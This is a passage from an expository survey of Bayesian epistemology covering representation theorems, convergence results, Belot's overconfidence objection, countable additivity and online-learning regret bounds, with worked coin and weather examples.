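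Ethan Bolker proved the representation theorem for this theory. Its axioms concern preferences between propositions and require, for instance, that "A or B" never rank above both A and B or below both. Such preferences can reveal credences. Suppose the forecaster would be equally glad to learn either of two incompatible propositions, A and B, and less glad to learn a third, C. Learning "A or C" is then less welcome than learning A, but the more likely A is, the smaller the difference. So if she finds "A or C" and "B or C" equally welcome, she must consider A and B equally likely.

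The test depends on A and B being equally desirable. When they are not, her preferences constrain their relative probabilities less tightly, and in general more than one probability function fits. Choose the scale so that a proposition certain to be true has desirability 0. From any P and D that fit her preferences, we can make another pair that fits them equally well:

P′(X) = P(X)(1 + cD(X))

D′(X) = D(X)/(1 + cD(X))

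Here c can be any number that keeps 1 + cD(X) positive for every proposition with positive probability. P′ is additive and still assigns probability 1 to a certainty. The product of probability and desirability is unchanged, so the averaging formula still holds. D′ increases with D, so both rank propositions in the same order.

For an example, suppose the forecaster finds a day at home dull, and would give 10 cents to avoid it. Her credences are 0.3 that she buys a ticket and it rains, 0.2 that she buys one and it stays dry, and 0.5 that she stays at home. With c = 0.012, the two representations are:

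| Proposition | P | D | P′ | D′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buys, and it rains | 0.30 | 50 | 0.48 | 31.3 |
| Stays home, or buys and it rains | 0.80 | 12.5 | 0.92 | 10.9 |
| Buys | 0.50 | 10 | 0.56 | 8.9 |
| Stays home | 0.50 | −10 | 0.44 | −11.4 |
| Stays home, or buys and it stays dry | 0.70 | −21.4 | 0.52 | −28.8 |
| Buys, and it stays dry | 0.20 | −50 | 0.08 | −125 |

Both columns of desirabilities put the propositions in the same order, so both representations describe a bettor who prefers buying to staying at home. But the two bettors are quite different. One thinks rain is 60% likely if she buys a ticket. The other thinks it is 86% likely (0.48/0.56), but dislikes losing so much that she isn't much keener on buying. Even the ranking of events by probability differs, since staying at home is more likely than buying a winning ticket under P but less likely under P′.

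This freedom disappears if desirability has no upper limit and no lower limit. Any c other than zero would then make 1 + cD(X) negative for some X, giving it a negative probability. If desirability has a limit in either direction, some other values of c are allowed, and P is not unique. Joyce proposed adding the agent's comparative judgements of likelihood to her preferences. Her judgement of whether she is more likely to stay at home or to buy a winning ticket would rule out one of the two functions in the table. But adding such judgements means giving up the aim of deriving belief from preference alone.

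### Credences about one's own acts

Savage's agent has credences only in events, which are sets of states. The forecaster might buy a ticket or stay at home in any given state, so no set of states amounts to the proposition that she buys one. Many outcomes aren't events either. Elliott, for example, is confident that he will eat dinner tomorrow, but if dinner depends partly on what he does, it isn't an event, and Savage's function P assigns it no probability.

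Elliott argues that this is a serious gap in the case for the probability axioms. Even if Savage's theorem proves that a rational agent's credences in events are coherent, her credences about her acts and their results might still be incoherent. The gap remains even if states and acts aren't independent, as long as a single state is compatible with both performing an act and not performing it, and states must allow both if she is to have a choice.

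Some philosophers deny that anything is missing. Wolfgang Spohn wrote in 1977 that it is absurd to attribute subjective probabilities to someone for things under her control. Others have since defended the same view under the slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction". One argument is that credences about one's present options play no role in rational choice, so we have no reason to suppose people have them.

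Elliott replies that utilities of events have no role in Savage's theory of choice either, yet people prefer some events to others. He also knows from experience that he usually chooses drinks with caffeine, and can be confident of doing so again even while he is deciding. If Spohn were right, Elliott would be confident about his choice of drink the day before and afterwards, but would have no credence about it while choosing. Conditionalization, the standard rule for changing credences, cannot make a credence disappear and then come back, so anyone who uses Savage's theorem to defend the probability axioms while siding with Spohn would have to give up that rule.

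These replies make it hard to deny that such credences exist. It is less clear whether a deliberating agent should use them, and Jeffrey's theory doesn't require her to. The desirability of buying a ticket depends on how likely rain is if she buys one, not on how likely she is to buy one. As long as her credence in buying is above zero, its size makes no difference to the choice.

Jeffrey's agent also doesn't need complete states. Savage's states must include everything that matters, whereas in Bolker's theorem every proposition with positive probability divides into more specific ones, without ever reaching a complete description of a world. Abram Demski, who works on the theory of rational agents, emphasizes this difference in his 2020 essay "An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions", where he prefers Jeffrey's form partly on grounds of computability. Suppose an agent cares only whether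 someone ever presses a certain button. A utility function on complete world histories should then be 1 for histories in which somebody presses the button and 0 for the rest. No program can compute this function, because however many days pass without a press, somebody might still press the button later. The goal still makes sense, and Jeffrey's agent can have a credence and a desirability for "someone presses it tomorrow" and "someone presses it eventually" without evaluating whole histories.

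This is a good reason to prefer Jeffrey's representation, though not his axioms, which still require the agent to rank infinitely many propositions consistently. The preferences in Jeffrey's theory are also harder to observe. Choices can reveal whether the forecaster would rather buy a ticket or stay at home, but not whether she would rather learn that it will rain or that her train will be late. Elliott thinks this makes Jeffrey's theorem less attractive to philosophers who hoped to explain belief in terms of behaviour.

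### Being representable and having credences

Proving that someone's preferences fit a probability function doesn't prove that the function describes her beliefs. Meacham and Weisberg give the analogy of a cash machine, which can be represented as a human bank teller who never tires but isn't one. In *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief* (2000), Zynda strengthens the objection by pointing out that the same preferences also fit degrees of belief that break the laws of probability, unless one assumes the expected utility framework.

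Suppose a forecaster has a degree of belief of 0.36 in rain and 0.16 in a dry day, and weights each outcome by the square root of her degree of belief in it. The weights are 0.6 and 0.4, so she chooses exactly as a coherent agent with credences of 0.6 and 0.4 would. Savage's uniqueness result doesn't exclude her, because it covers only agents whose beliefs are probabilities and who maximize expected utility.

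The usual reply is that a person's credences just are whatever makes the best sense of their preferences. Patrick Maher defended a version of this reply, drawing on Lewis's view that interpreting people means finding beliefs and desires that rationalize what they do. Meacham and Weisberg respond with a dilemma. If the theorem's functions are supposed to match people's beliefs and desires in the ordinary sense, the evidence is against it. For example, people drive three miles to save ten cents a gallon and spend more on the extra petrol than they save. If instead "credence" is defined as whatever the theorem assigns, then everyone who has credences maximizes expected utility by definition, and it is pointless to tell people that they ought to. Elliott points out that there are also theorems for other decision rules, some of which fit actual behaviour better, so the interpretive approach doesn't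 depend on expected utility.

Christensen tried to connect preferences to degrees of belief with a norm instead of a definition. The norm is that people ought to prefer staking a prize on whichever event they think more likely. Meacham and Weisberg answer that this constrains only the order of people's degrees of belief. The forecaster whose degrees of belief are 0.36 in rain and 0.16 in no rain satisfies the norm by betting on rain, even though the two numbers don't sum to 1.

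Zynda's own solution is that only the order is real. On this view, 0.6 and 0.4 are one way of writing down her beliefs, and 0.36 and 0.16 are another. Rationality then requires the ranking of events to meet de Finetti's conditions, not the numerical axioms. Meacham and Weisberg think this view leaves out too much, because people consider some things *much* more likely than others, and this affects how they behave. Someone choosing whether to stake a prize on 2 + 2 = 4 or on George W. Bush being an alien decides at once, but would take longer to choose between Bush being an alien and Dick Cheney being one.

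A detailed enough ranking can recover part of what is missing. If the forecaster ranks both rain and a late train against sets of coin sequences, then "rain is much more likely than a late train" can mean that rain is as likely as a much larger set of sequences than a late train is. But few people have rankings this detailed.

### Credences for agents who make mistakes

Neth's theorem also builds on the ranking of events, and it doesn't assume that the agent maximizes expected utility. His axioms restrict only bets with two prizes, a better one if some event happens and a worse one if it doesn't. The agent must rank bets with the same prizes consistently, and which event she prefers to bet on must not depend on the prizes. She must never prefer a bet to its better prize for certain, or its worse prize for certain to the bet. Adding the same extra winning event to two bets must not reverse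 her preference between them. Together with Savage's divisibility condition and the assumption that she prefers at least one outcome to another, these axioms yield a unique finitely additive probability function by the same coin-ruler construction.

Her other preferences can be as muddled as she likes. She can have Allais's preferences, or be unable to compare a career as a doctor with one as a rock star. She can even make the mistake that Birnbaum and Navarrete reported in 1998, when most of their subjects preferred a lottery with a 10% chance of $12, a 5% chance of $90 and an 85% chance of $96 to one with a 5% chance of $12, a 5% chance of $14 and a 90% chance of $96. The lottery they rejected was better, because for any amount, it gives at least as high a chance of winning that much or more.

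Because the theorem allows such mistakes, the credences it yields can be used to correct them. In Neth's example, Ann would rather win a dollar if a marble is red than if it is black. She then has to choose between two tickets that both pay $2 if the marble is yellow. One also pays $1 if it is red, and the other pays $1 if it is black. An adviser can infer from her earlier choice that she thinks red is more likely, and recommend the ticket that pays on red. The theorem's axioms don't guarantee that she already prefers that ticket. Savage's axioms do, so she wouldn't need the advice if she satisfied them.

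Neth's axioms still exclude some agents who seem to have beliefs. A gambler who enjoys risk may prefer a bet to getting its better prize for certain, and someone with no opinion on whether life on Mars is more likely than rain tomorrow has an incomplete ranking of events. Neth suggests that some of the axioms are conditions for measuring credences, not for having them. A Zen monk who is indifferent between all outcomes may have credences, but nobody could discover them from his preferences. Neth favours the view that the ranking of events is psychologically real and the probability function is a convenient way of describing it.

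This partly answers the objection, since the ranking no longer depends on a decision rule that people break, but the problem of the taxi fare remains. If money is worth 50% more to the forecaster on wet days, whatever the size of the prize, she satisfies all of Neth's axioms and yet bets on rain when she thinks it no more likely than not. The theorem then assigns her a credence of 0.6 in rain when her actual credence is 0.5.

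## What coherent believers can fail to learn, and what convergence theorems promise

Even if the arguments from bets and preferences all succeed, and every rational agent's credences obey the probability axioms, the axioms still allow priors like the forecaster's. That prior gave every sequence of wet and dry days the same credence, so the forecaster learned nothing from a hundred wet days.

### Two coherent priors for a coin

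The forecaster is now watching someone toss a coin. The same prior now gives each sequence of N tosses a credence of (1/2)ᴺ. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap considered this uniform measure in his work on inductive logic and rejected it because it prevents learning. After a thousand heads in a row, the forecaster's credence in another head is her prior credence in 1,001 heads divided by her prior credence in 1,000:

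(1/2)¹⁰⁰¹ / (1/2)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 1/2

The answer is the same after any other sequence of a thousand tosses. She behaves like someone certain that the coin is fair, so she treats a run of heads as coincidence.

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule that does learn. After h heads in N tosses, her credence that the next toss lands heads should be (h+1)/(N+2). Conditionalization gives this result if she starts out thinking that the tosses are independent and that every bias of the coin is equally likely. The two priors already differ over the first two tosses:

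| | Heads, heads | Heads, tails | Tails, heads | Tails, tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform measure | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Laplace's rule | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/3 |

Each row adds up to 1, and a bookie can't make a Dutch book against either believer. But under Laplace's rule, a single head raises her credence that the next toss will land heads to 2/3, and a thousand heads in a row raise it to 1,001/1,002. If the coin has a fixed bias and the tosses are independent, her forecast converges to that bias with probability 1.

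Other sequences cause trouble for Laplace's rule. If heads and tails strictly alternate, her forecast settles near 1/2, which misses the pattern but at least gets the frequency right. Suppose instead that the results come in blocks, each twice as long as the one before: 1 head, 2 tails, 4 heads, 8 tails and so on. At the end of each block, her forecasts are:

| Tosses so far | Heads | Tails | Block just ended | Credence that the next toss is the same |
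|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | heads | 2/3 = 0.667 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | tails | 3/5 = 0.600 |
| 7 | 5 | 2 | heads | 6/9 = 0.667 |
| 15 | 5 | 10 | tails | 11/17 = 0.647 |
| 31 | 21 | 10 | heads | 22/33 = 0.667 |
| 63 | 21 | 42 | tails | 43/65 = 0.662 |

After every block of heads her credence in heads is exactly 2/3, and after successive blocks of tails her credence in tails approaches 2/3 from below. Each time, the next block contains only the outcome she considers less likely, and it is longer than the whole sequence so far. In the first 1,023 tosses, she gives a credence above 1/2 to the wrong outcome 341 times, while someone who expected each toss to repeat the last would be wrong nine times.

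More tosses don't help her. Her prior covers only coins with a fixed bias, for which the frequency of heads settles down, but in this sequence it swings between about 1/3 and 2/3 forever. After 31 tosses, she assigns a probability of less than one in a billion to the 32 tails that come next. When they come, she concludes only that the coin's bias is different from what she had thought.

### Savage's axioms and rational belief

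Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2007) argue in *Rationality of Belief* that satisfying Savage's axioms is neither sufficient nor necessary for an agent's beliefs to be rational, though many economists treat it as sufficient. To show that it isn't sufficient, they describe a graduate student who is certain that he is among the best economists in the world. When he fails his exams, he conditionalizes and infers that his professors aren't clever enough to appreciate him. He is deluded, even though he may satisfy all of Savage's axioms throughout.

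A Bayesian could exclude the student by forbidding credences of 0 and 1 in matters of fact. This ban on closed-mindedness is plausible, but it isn't enough to make coherent agents learn. It would still allow an agent whose credences follow the uniform measure, who gives every finite sequence of tosses a positive credence and never learns from them.

The case against necessity uses two coins. You have tossed one a thousand times and seen 500 heads, and you know nothing about the other. Symmetry suggests a credence of 1/2 in heads for both, but you have a good deal of evidence about the first coin and none about the second. Suppose you would therefore rather bet on the first coin, whether on heads or tails. This violates the sure-thing principle. A bet on heads with the known coin and the same bet with the unknown coin have different results only if the coins land differently. Now change both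 bets so that they pay nothing if both coins land heads and pay out if both land tails. The first becomes a bet on tails with the unknown coin, and the second a bet on tails with the known coin. Because both bets changed in the same way, the sure-thing principle says you should still prefer the first, which means preferring the unknown coin when betting on tails.

With a single prior, the amount of evidence behind a credence affects how easily the credence changes. If both coins land heads ten times in a row, Laplace's rule moves the forecast for the unknown coin to 11/12 and the forecast for the known one only to about 0.505. Gilboa and colleagues' claim that the Bayesian approach can't distinguish symmetry based on information from symmetry based on ignorance is therefore too strong. However, a single prior can't treat the coins differently in a single bet.

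Their argument is stronger for questions without any symmetry, such as how likely a war is. Past wars aren't repetitions of one experiment, so their frequency is a poor guide, and people know too much about war and peace to treat them as equally likely. Savage's theorem derives a credence from preferences, but a sensible person who has to bet on a war would first consider how likely it is and then form a preference. Most of Savage's axioms help with this kind of reasoning. Transitivity, for example, combines a reason to prefer A to B with a reason to prefer B to C into a reason to prefer A to C. But completeness requires a preference between any two acts without supplying a reason for that preference.

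Economists often deal with such difficulties by enlarging the set of states until it covers everything relevant, including how evidence bears on hypotheses. Learning is then just conditionalization. The 2009 version of *Rationality of Belief* objects that this leaves nothing to base the prior on. Any information that could guide the choice of prior is already part of the description of the states, so the prior must be whatever the agent believed before she had that information.

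Gilboa and colleagues reply to Dutch book arguments that real people would notice something was wrong long before a bookie had ruined them. Evolution might eliminate agents who break the axioms, but only where similar choices come up repeatedly, and there the agents would have frequencies to base their beliefs on anyway. In a companion note, *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?* (2009), they conclude that an agent without enough information for a prior does better to admit this than to pretend to have one. Whether this refutes Savage depends on whether completeness is a requirement of rationality or only a convenience, but the deluded student is a problem for his axioms in either case.

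### Why Bayesians expect to converge

Bayesians usually reply that a bad prior matters less as evidence comes in. One theorem behind this reply concerns a single agent. Before the forecaster sees the next toss, her credence in any hypothesis equals the average of her possible credences afterwards, weighted by how likely she thinks each is. Under Laplace's rule, her credence that the second toss will land heads starts at 1/2, and the first toss moves it to 2/3 or 1/3 with equal probability. Mathematicians call a quantity like this a martingale, and a martingale that stays between fixed limits converges with probability 1.

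A trading argument shows why. It involves a ticket that pays $1 if the hypothesis is true and always sells at the forecaster's current credence. A trader buys one ticket when the price is 40 cents or less, sells it when the price is 60 cents or more, and repeats. Each round trip makes at least 20 cents, and he can lose at most 40 cents on a final unsold ticket. The forecaster considers every price fair, so she must expect him to break even. She must therefore expect at most two round trips on average, which means she gives probability 0 to infinitely many. The same argument works for any other pair of prices, so her prior gives probability 1 to her credence converging.

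A further step shows that if the whole infinite sequence of evidence would settle whether the hypothesis is true, then, again with probability 1, her credence goes to 1 if it is true and to 0 if it is false. Some questions don't meet this condition. In *Bayesian Orgulity*, Belot (2013) points out that tossing a coin can reveal whether it favours heads or tails but not whether it is a nickel or a dime.

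The Blackwell–Dubins theorem, set out in QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, concerns two agents who conditionalize on the same data. Their priors, P and Q, are countably additive and defined over the same infinite sequences, and Q gives probability 0 to every event to which P does. Under these conditions, the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any future event shrinks to zero, with probability 1 according to Q. If P also gives probability 0 to every event to which Q does, both agents are certain that their opinions will merge. If Q represents the true chances, the agent with prior P comes to predict the whole future as well as someone who knew those chances. For this, it is enough that P gives the true hypothesis positive weight.

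The condition can easily fail. If a coin's bias towards heads is exactly 0.7, the long-run frequency of heads will be 0.7 with probability 1. Laplace's rule spreads credence evenly over all possible biases, so it gives this frequency, like any other exact frequency, probability 0. The theorem therefore doesn't apply. Someone who follows Laplace's rule and someone who knows the bias will come to agree about the next toss, but never about whether the long-run frequency is exactly 0.7.

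Agents who disagree about what has probability 0 can also move further apart as they learn. The uniform measure and Laplace's rule both start with a credence of 1/2 in heads, but after a thousand heads their credences in heads on the next toss are 0.5 and 0.999. In a chapter of *Essays on Learning and Induction* (Nielsen 2019), Nielsen and Rush Stewart argue that nothing justifies assuming that real or rational agents agree about which events have probability 0. They find that without this assumption, opinions can polarize even when agents share an endless stream of evidence.

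Spreading credence widely doesn't always lead an agent to the truth. For a process with finitely many possible outcomes, such as a coin or a die, David Freedman proved in 1963 that an agent converges to the true chances exactly when her prior gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of them. He also showed that with infinitely many possible outcomes, such a prior can still lead an agent, on ordinary data, to become ever more certain of a false hypothesis. Some priors ensure convergence whatever the true chances are, but coherence doesn't require an agent to choose one of them.

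### Belot's charge of overconfidence

All these results hold "with probability 1", and in the theorem for a single agent that probability comes from her own prior. A forecaster who uses Laplace's rule is certain from the start that the frequency of heads will converge. Her prior gives the block sequence probability 0, so the sequence is not a counterexample to the theorem. Nielsen shows that conditionalization reaches stable credences on every sequence only if the probabilities of the propositions the agent might learn all stay above some fixed positive number. If that number were one in a million, she could allow for at most a million different infinite sequences, and few people would accept that limit as a requirement of rationality.

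Belot turned the qualification into an objection. In his example, a forecaster sees an infinite sequence of heads and tails one toss at a time and has to judge whether the whole sequence is periodic, meaning that it repeats one finite pattern forever. She succeeds if her credence that it is periodic eventually stays at or above 1/2 when it is, and below 1/2 when it isn't. Any finite run of tosses could be the start of either kind of sequence. Belot calls a prior open-minded if, after any such run, further tosses could move her credence to either side of 1/2.

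Suppose she gives half her credence to a fair coin and half to a list of all the periodic sequences, with nine tenths of that half on the first, nine tenths of the remainder on the second, and so on. An adversary who chooses the tosses can raise her credence that the sequence is periodic by following a periodic sequence that fits the tosses so far. The weight of that sequence stays the same, while each toss halves the weight of the fair coin. To lower her credence, he makes each toss contradict the periodic sequence she currently thinks most likely. Each such toss divides the total weight of the periodic sequences by at least nine, but only halves the weight of the fair coin. By alternating between the two methods, he can keep her changing her mind forever.

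Every open-minded prior has sequences like this on which it fails, and a prior that isn't open-minded will at some point lead to a fixed answer that may be wrong. So every prior fails on infinitely many sequences, yet assigns probability 0 to the set of them. For open-minded priors, Belot shows that failure is even typical, in a topological sense that he illustrates with a game. Two players build an infinite sequence by taking turns adding a finite run of tosses of any length. A property is typical if the second player can ensure that the finished sequence has it. To ensure failure, the second player only has to add, at every turn, a run that brings the forecaster's credence above 1/2 and then below it.

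Every method fails on this problem, so Belot criticizes the Bayesian only for being unable to admit that she might fail. She may think that her prior is the best one available and also that it might fail, but she must give that possibility zero credence, whatever her prior. She can't repair her prior by moving some credence to the sequences on which it fails, because the new prior will fail on infinitely many others.

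Belot argues that she can't dismiss the troublesome sequences as far-fetched, like the hypothesis that an evil demon is deceiving her, because the tosses eventually rule out every false hypothesis about the sequence. It would also be odd for her to decide that open-minded priors are irrational. Suppose the data record which of two points on Hyperion, a moon of Saturn, is closer to the planet each second. An astronomer may think that the motion is probably chaotic and possibly periodic. If open-minded priors were irrational, rationality would require the astronomer to expect that some finite stretch of data could settle the matter for good.

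The weakest part of the argument is its use of "typical". The second player in Belot's game could also add enough heads to bring their frequency above 99%, and then enough tails to bring it below 1%. So in a typical sequence the frequency of heads swings forever between nearly 0 and nearly 1, an extreme form of the block sequence. Anyone who treated typical sequences as the likely ones would have to be certain in advance that frequencies never settle. Kadane, Schervish and colleagues, in *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences*, call the topological conditions self-defeating because they demand such extreme prior credences. They suggest that modesty should instead mean letting new facts resolve disputes between rival opinions, and they use the Blackwell–Dubins theorem to explain when that works. Failure is also less widespread than Belot's example suggests. *Pride and Probability* identifies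 several classes of problem in which convergence is topologically typical, though every sufficiently complex class includes problems in which it isn't.

These replies don't touch the basic complaint, which needs only sequences on which the forecaster would fail and to which she must give probability 0. Simon Huttegger (2015) answered it by reading the theorems as statements about large but finite samples. If her credence converges with probability 1, then for any margin of error there is a number of observations after which she expects, with as much confidence as one likes short of certainty, to be within that margin. Under Laplace's rule the expected squared difference between her forecast and the coin's bias after N tosses is

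1 / (6(N+2))

After a thousand tosses, this makes her at least 93% confident of being within 0.05 of the true bias. She keeps some doubt after any finite number of tosses, which makes her certainty about the infinite limit much less objectionable. But her doubts still come from the same prior, and they allow only for bad luck with a coin of fixed bias. They don't reflect the possibility that the coin has no fixed bias, as her one chance in a billion for the next block of tails showed.

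### Finite and countable additivity

Adam Elga (2016) replied that Belot's charge doesn't apply to Bayesians who don't require countable additivity, since they can be as unsure as they like that they will converge.

Suppose an ornithologist has credence 1/2 that every raven she will ever examine is black, and credence 1/2 that there will be a white one somewhere in the series. Like someone facing de Finetti's lottery over the whole numbers, she gives credence 0 to each position at which the first white raven could come. Because her credences are finitely additive, she is certain that the first million birds will be black, since the first white one has credence 0 of coming at any of those million positions. When she has seen a million black ravens, conditionalization therefore leaves her credence that a white one is still to come at 1/2. The same holds after any finite number, so if all the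 ravens are black, she will never learn it. She can work this out before she starts, so she has credence 1/2 that she will never converge to the truth.

Countable additivity rules her out. It would require her credences for the possible positions of the first white raven to add up to 1/2, so some finite set of positions would have a total credence of at least 0.49. Once those birds had all turned out black, at most 0.01 would be left for a white raven, against 0.5 for none, so her credence in a white one would be at most 0.01/0.51, or about 2%. Under countable additivity, she must expect a white raven fairly early or not at all, which lets her learn from black ones.

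The example also shows why the Blackwell–Dubins theorem needs countable additivity. The ornithologist gives probability 1/2 to the hypothesis that all the ravens are black, yet she doesn't come to agree with someone who knows that it is true. Pomatto, Al-Najjar and Sandroni (2014) say that an opinion has the "Blackwell–Dubins property" if it merges with every opinion that meets the theorem's condition. Her opinion lacks this property, which all countably additive opinions have.

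A bookie could exploit her with infinitely many bets. For each bird, he would get a free ticket from her that pays him $1 if that bird is the first white raven. He would also sell her, for 50 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if there is a white raven at all. If one turns up, she collects a dollar and pays a dollar. If none does, neither ticket holder collects anything. Either way she loses the 50 cents she paid. With any finite number of these bets, the first white raven might come later than all the birds she has bet on, and she would then make a profit. De Finetti's theorem covers only finite sets of bets, so it doesn't rule out her credences. Savage's axioms alone don't either.

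This is where the two traditions first recommend different kinds of belief. Consistency, tested with finitely many bets, supports finitely additive credences, but the Bayesian guarantee of learning depends on countably additive ones. Kevin Kelly and Cory Juhl, who both work on formal learning theory, raised this dependence as an objection to the convergence theorems. The usual coherence arguments don't justify the axiom of countable additivity, so coherence alone doesn't guarantee learning. The bold ornithologist in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy doesn't need the axiom, because her method succeeds on every possible sequence of ravens and not just with probability 1.

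A Bayesian can respond in several ways. She can accept infinite sets of bets as a fair test, although no bookie could arrange one. She can follow Elga and give up the general guarantee of convergence, though some finitely additive credences do converge, and Nielsen investigates which. Or she can adopt countable additivity because it makes learning possible. This last response seems the most natural, but she would then be choosing a representation of belief because it allows learning, so coherence would no longer be her only foundation.

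### Adding hypotheses midway

The forecaster who faced the block sequence already had a countably additive prior, so requiring countable additivity wouldn't have helped her. She needed another hypothesis, which conditionalization can't supply. She also couldn't have included every possible hypothesis at the start, even in theory. Hilary Putnam proved this for computable methods with a diagonal argument.

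Abner Shimony proposed that Bayesians should work with the hypotheses that somebody has seriously put forward, plus a "catch-all" that stands for all the others. Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn developed this into open-minded Bayesianism, a term they use differently from Belot. In one version, the catch-all has a prior with no definite value, and the agent takes the prior for each new hypothesis out of it. Another version has no catch-all. When a new hypothesis arrives, the agent gives it whatever credence p she likes and multiplies her credence in each of the others by 1 − p.

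*On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism* (Sterkenburg and de Heide, 2021) shows that open-minded Bayesians can fail to converge even when the true hypothesis is in their set. Suppose a coin is fair and the forecaster has included that hypothesis from the beginning. Before every toss, someone proposes a new theory that all future tosses will land heads, and she gives it credence 1/2. Each time the coin lands tails, these theories fail, but a new one replaces them before the next toss. Her credence in heads is always at least 0.75, because at least half of her credence is in theories that predict heads for certain and the rest is in theories that give heads probability 1/2.

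Giving new hypotheses small priors doesn't help if they get credit for fitting the old data. After twenty tosses of a fair coin, someone can devise a theory that implies exactly those results, which have a probability of about one in a million if the coin is fair. Even with a prior of 0.001, against 0.5 for the fair-coin hypothesis, the new theory ends up about 2,000 times as probable.

Sterkenburg and de Heide's solution is to give a new hypothesis no credit for fitting past data. The agent treats it as if it had assigned the old data the same probability she did, so it enters with just its prior. All the new hypotheses must share a limited stock of prior probability. If the true hypothesis is in her set, or enters it later, her forecasts then converge to the true chances with probability 1. In the block sequence, suppose somebody suggests after 63 tosses that the runs keep doubling, and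 the forecaster gives this a credence of 0.01. Ten more tosses, all heads, raise that credence above 0.99.

The rule protects an agent against theories made to fit old data, but it also denies credit to theories that explain old data without having been fitted to it. Much of the early support for Einstein's general theory of relativity came from an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for decades. An agent who followed the rule strictly would have ignored this evidence. The rule also doesn't help her think of the hypothesis about doubling runs, so somebody still has to suggest it.

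### Convergence as the point of rational credence

In these proposals, convergence is an advantage that a rational agent may have or lack. Ye's *Permissivism, the Value of Rationality, and a Convergence-Theoretic Epistemology* makes it part of what rationality is. Ye starts from a problem for permissivism, the view that people with the same evidence can rationally have different credences. Most Bayesians are permissivists, since they allow many priors. Sophie Horowitz argued that permissivists can't explain why rational credences are worth having. Suppose the rational credences in some claim run from 0.6 to 0.9, and yours is 0.9. If you measure inaccuracy by squared distance from the truth, you expect the irrational credence 0.95 to be more accurate than the rational credence 0.6, because their expected inaccuracies are 0.0925 and 0.18.

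Ye answers that the value of a rational credence lies in how it responds to further evidence. Say your credence in a claim is 0.3, Hanna's is 0.9 and Leo's is 0. You expect Leo's to be more accurate than Hanna's at the moment. But if the claim is true and Hanna's prior is suitable, her credence will move towards 1 as evidence comes in, while Leo's will stay at 0 whatever he sees. Ye therefore requires rational credences to do better than irrational ones at converging to the truth. This can mean converging in more possible worlds, converging faster, or changing one's mind less often on the way. Many priors can do equally well by these measures, so the requirement fits permissivism. The requirement also explains what is wrong with the deluded student, which Savage's axioms couldn't do.

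On this view, what counts as rational depends on the question and on which possibilities remain open, as it did in formal learning theory's examples of ravens and emeralds. Ye accepts this, and thinks that if someone had no interest in learning any empirical fact, it presumably wouldn't matter whether they expected past patterns to continue or expected the opposite.

A more serious worry is that convergence constrains short-run belief so little. A forecaster could keep her credence in heads at 1/2 for the first million tosses, whatever happened, and use Laplace's rule on the tosses after that. She would be coherent and would converge on every bias that Laplace's rule does. Ye's inclusion of speed gives a reason to prefer the ordinary rule, and speed may constrain short-run belief in other ways too. In a chapter written with Eric Wofsey, Nielsen studies methods for predicting long-run frequencies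 and proves that, for this kind of problem, any method that converges at the best possible speed is dynamically coherent. Dynamic coherence is a condition on how a method's predictions fit together over time.

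## Regret and calibration without a true hypothesis

Convergence theorems offer little to an agent whose hypotheses are all false, as the forecaster's were when she used Laplace's rule on the block sequence. Computer scientists who study online learning prove a different kind of guarantee, which compares the learner with a fixed list of other forecasters on whatever sequence occurs. It does not assume that any of these forecasters is right or that the sequence comes from a random process.

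### Regret against the best adviser

Suppose N advisers each give the forecaster a probability of rain every morning, and she then announces her own. At the end of the day, everyone incurs a loss that depends on their forecast and the weather. Let L be her total loss after T days, and Lᵢ the total loss of adviser i. Her regret is

R = L − (the smallest of L₁, …, L_N)

A common measure is log loss, which is −ln p for someone who gave probability p to what happened. The loss is 0.11 for a probability of 0.9, 0.69 for 0.5 and 2.30 for 0.1.

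With log loss, she can keep her regret small by treating the advisers as hypotheses, giving each a prior of 1/N, and conditionalizing. Let Pᵢ(x) be the probability that adviser i's forecasts give to a whole sequence of weather x. Her own credence in x is the average

M(x) = [P₁(x) + … + P_N(x)] / N

No term in the sum is negative, so M(x) is at least Pᵢ(x)/N for every adviser. Taking logarithms gives

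−ln M(x) ≤ −ln Pᵢ(x) + ln N

M(x) is the product of the probabilities she gave each day to the weather that occurred, so −ln M(x) is her total log loss. Likewise, −ln Pᵢ(x) is adviser i's total log loss. Her regret is therefore at most ln N on every sequence, however long. With ten advisers, that is at most 2.3 in total, or 0.00023 a day over 10,000 days.

Suppose a forecaster has two advisers for the first 1,023 tosses of the block sequence. One follows Laplace's rule and has a total log loss of about 654. The other starts at 1/2 and then gives probability 0.99 to each toss repeating the last, for a total loss of about 52. If the forecaster starts with half her weight on each adviser, her total loss is at most about 53, even though neither adviser is right. The second treats every toss as having a 1% chance of ending the run, but the runs actually double in length.

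Her method is ordinary conditionalization, but this defence of it doesn't rely on a Dutch book argument or assume that any adviser is right. She could be certain that all of them are wrong and still have a reason to weight them this way. Her weights then measure how well each adviser has done, and she need not regard them as credences that the adviser is right.

The guarantee only limits how much worse she does than her best adviser, so she can still do badly if all her advisers do. Suppose one adviser always forecasts a 0.7 chance of rain and the other 0.4, and the weather repeats seven wet days and three dry ones. Her total regret never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69, but she loses about 0.61 a day on average because neither adviser follows the cycle.

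### Exponential weights

Many decisions have losses of another kind, such as 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. With losses like these, a predictable forecaster can do very badly. Suppose one of her advisers always says "rain", the other always says "dry", and an adversary who knows her method makes the weather the opposite of what she predicts. She is wrong every day, while one of her advisers is right at least half the time.

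She can protect herself by choosing an adviser at random each day, as long as the adversary has to fix the weather before she draws. In the exponential-weights algorithm, her chance of following adviser i is proportional to

exp(−ηLᵢ)

where Lᵢ is that adviser's loss so far and η, the learning rate, is a positive number. For log loss with η = 1 this expression is just Pᵢ(x), so conditionalization is a special case.

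The proof for losses between 0 and 1 follows the sum of these expressions, W. It starts at N, and after T days it is still at least exp(−ηL*), where L* is the best adviser's loss. So ln W falls by at most ηL* + ln N. On each day, by an inequality of Wassily Hoeffding's, ln W falls by at least η times her expected loss that day, minus η²/8. Adding up the days and writing L for her total expected loss,

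L − L* ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8

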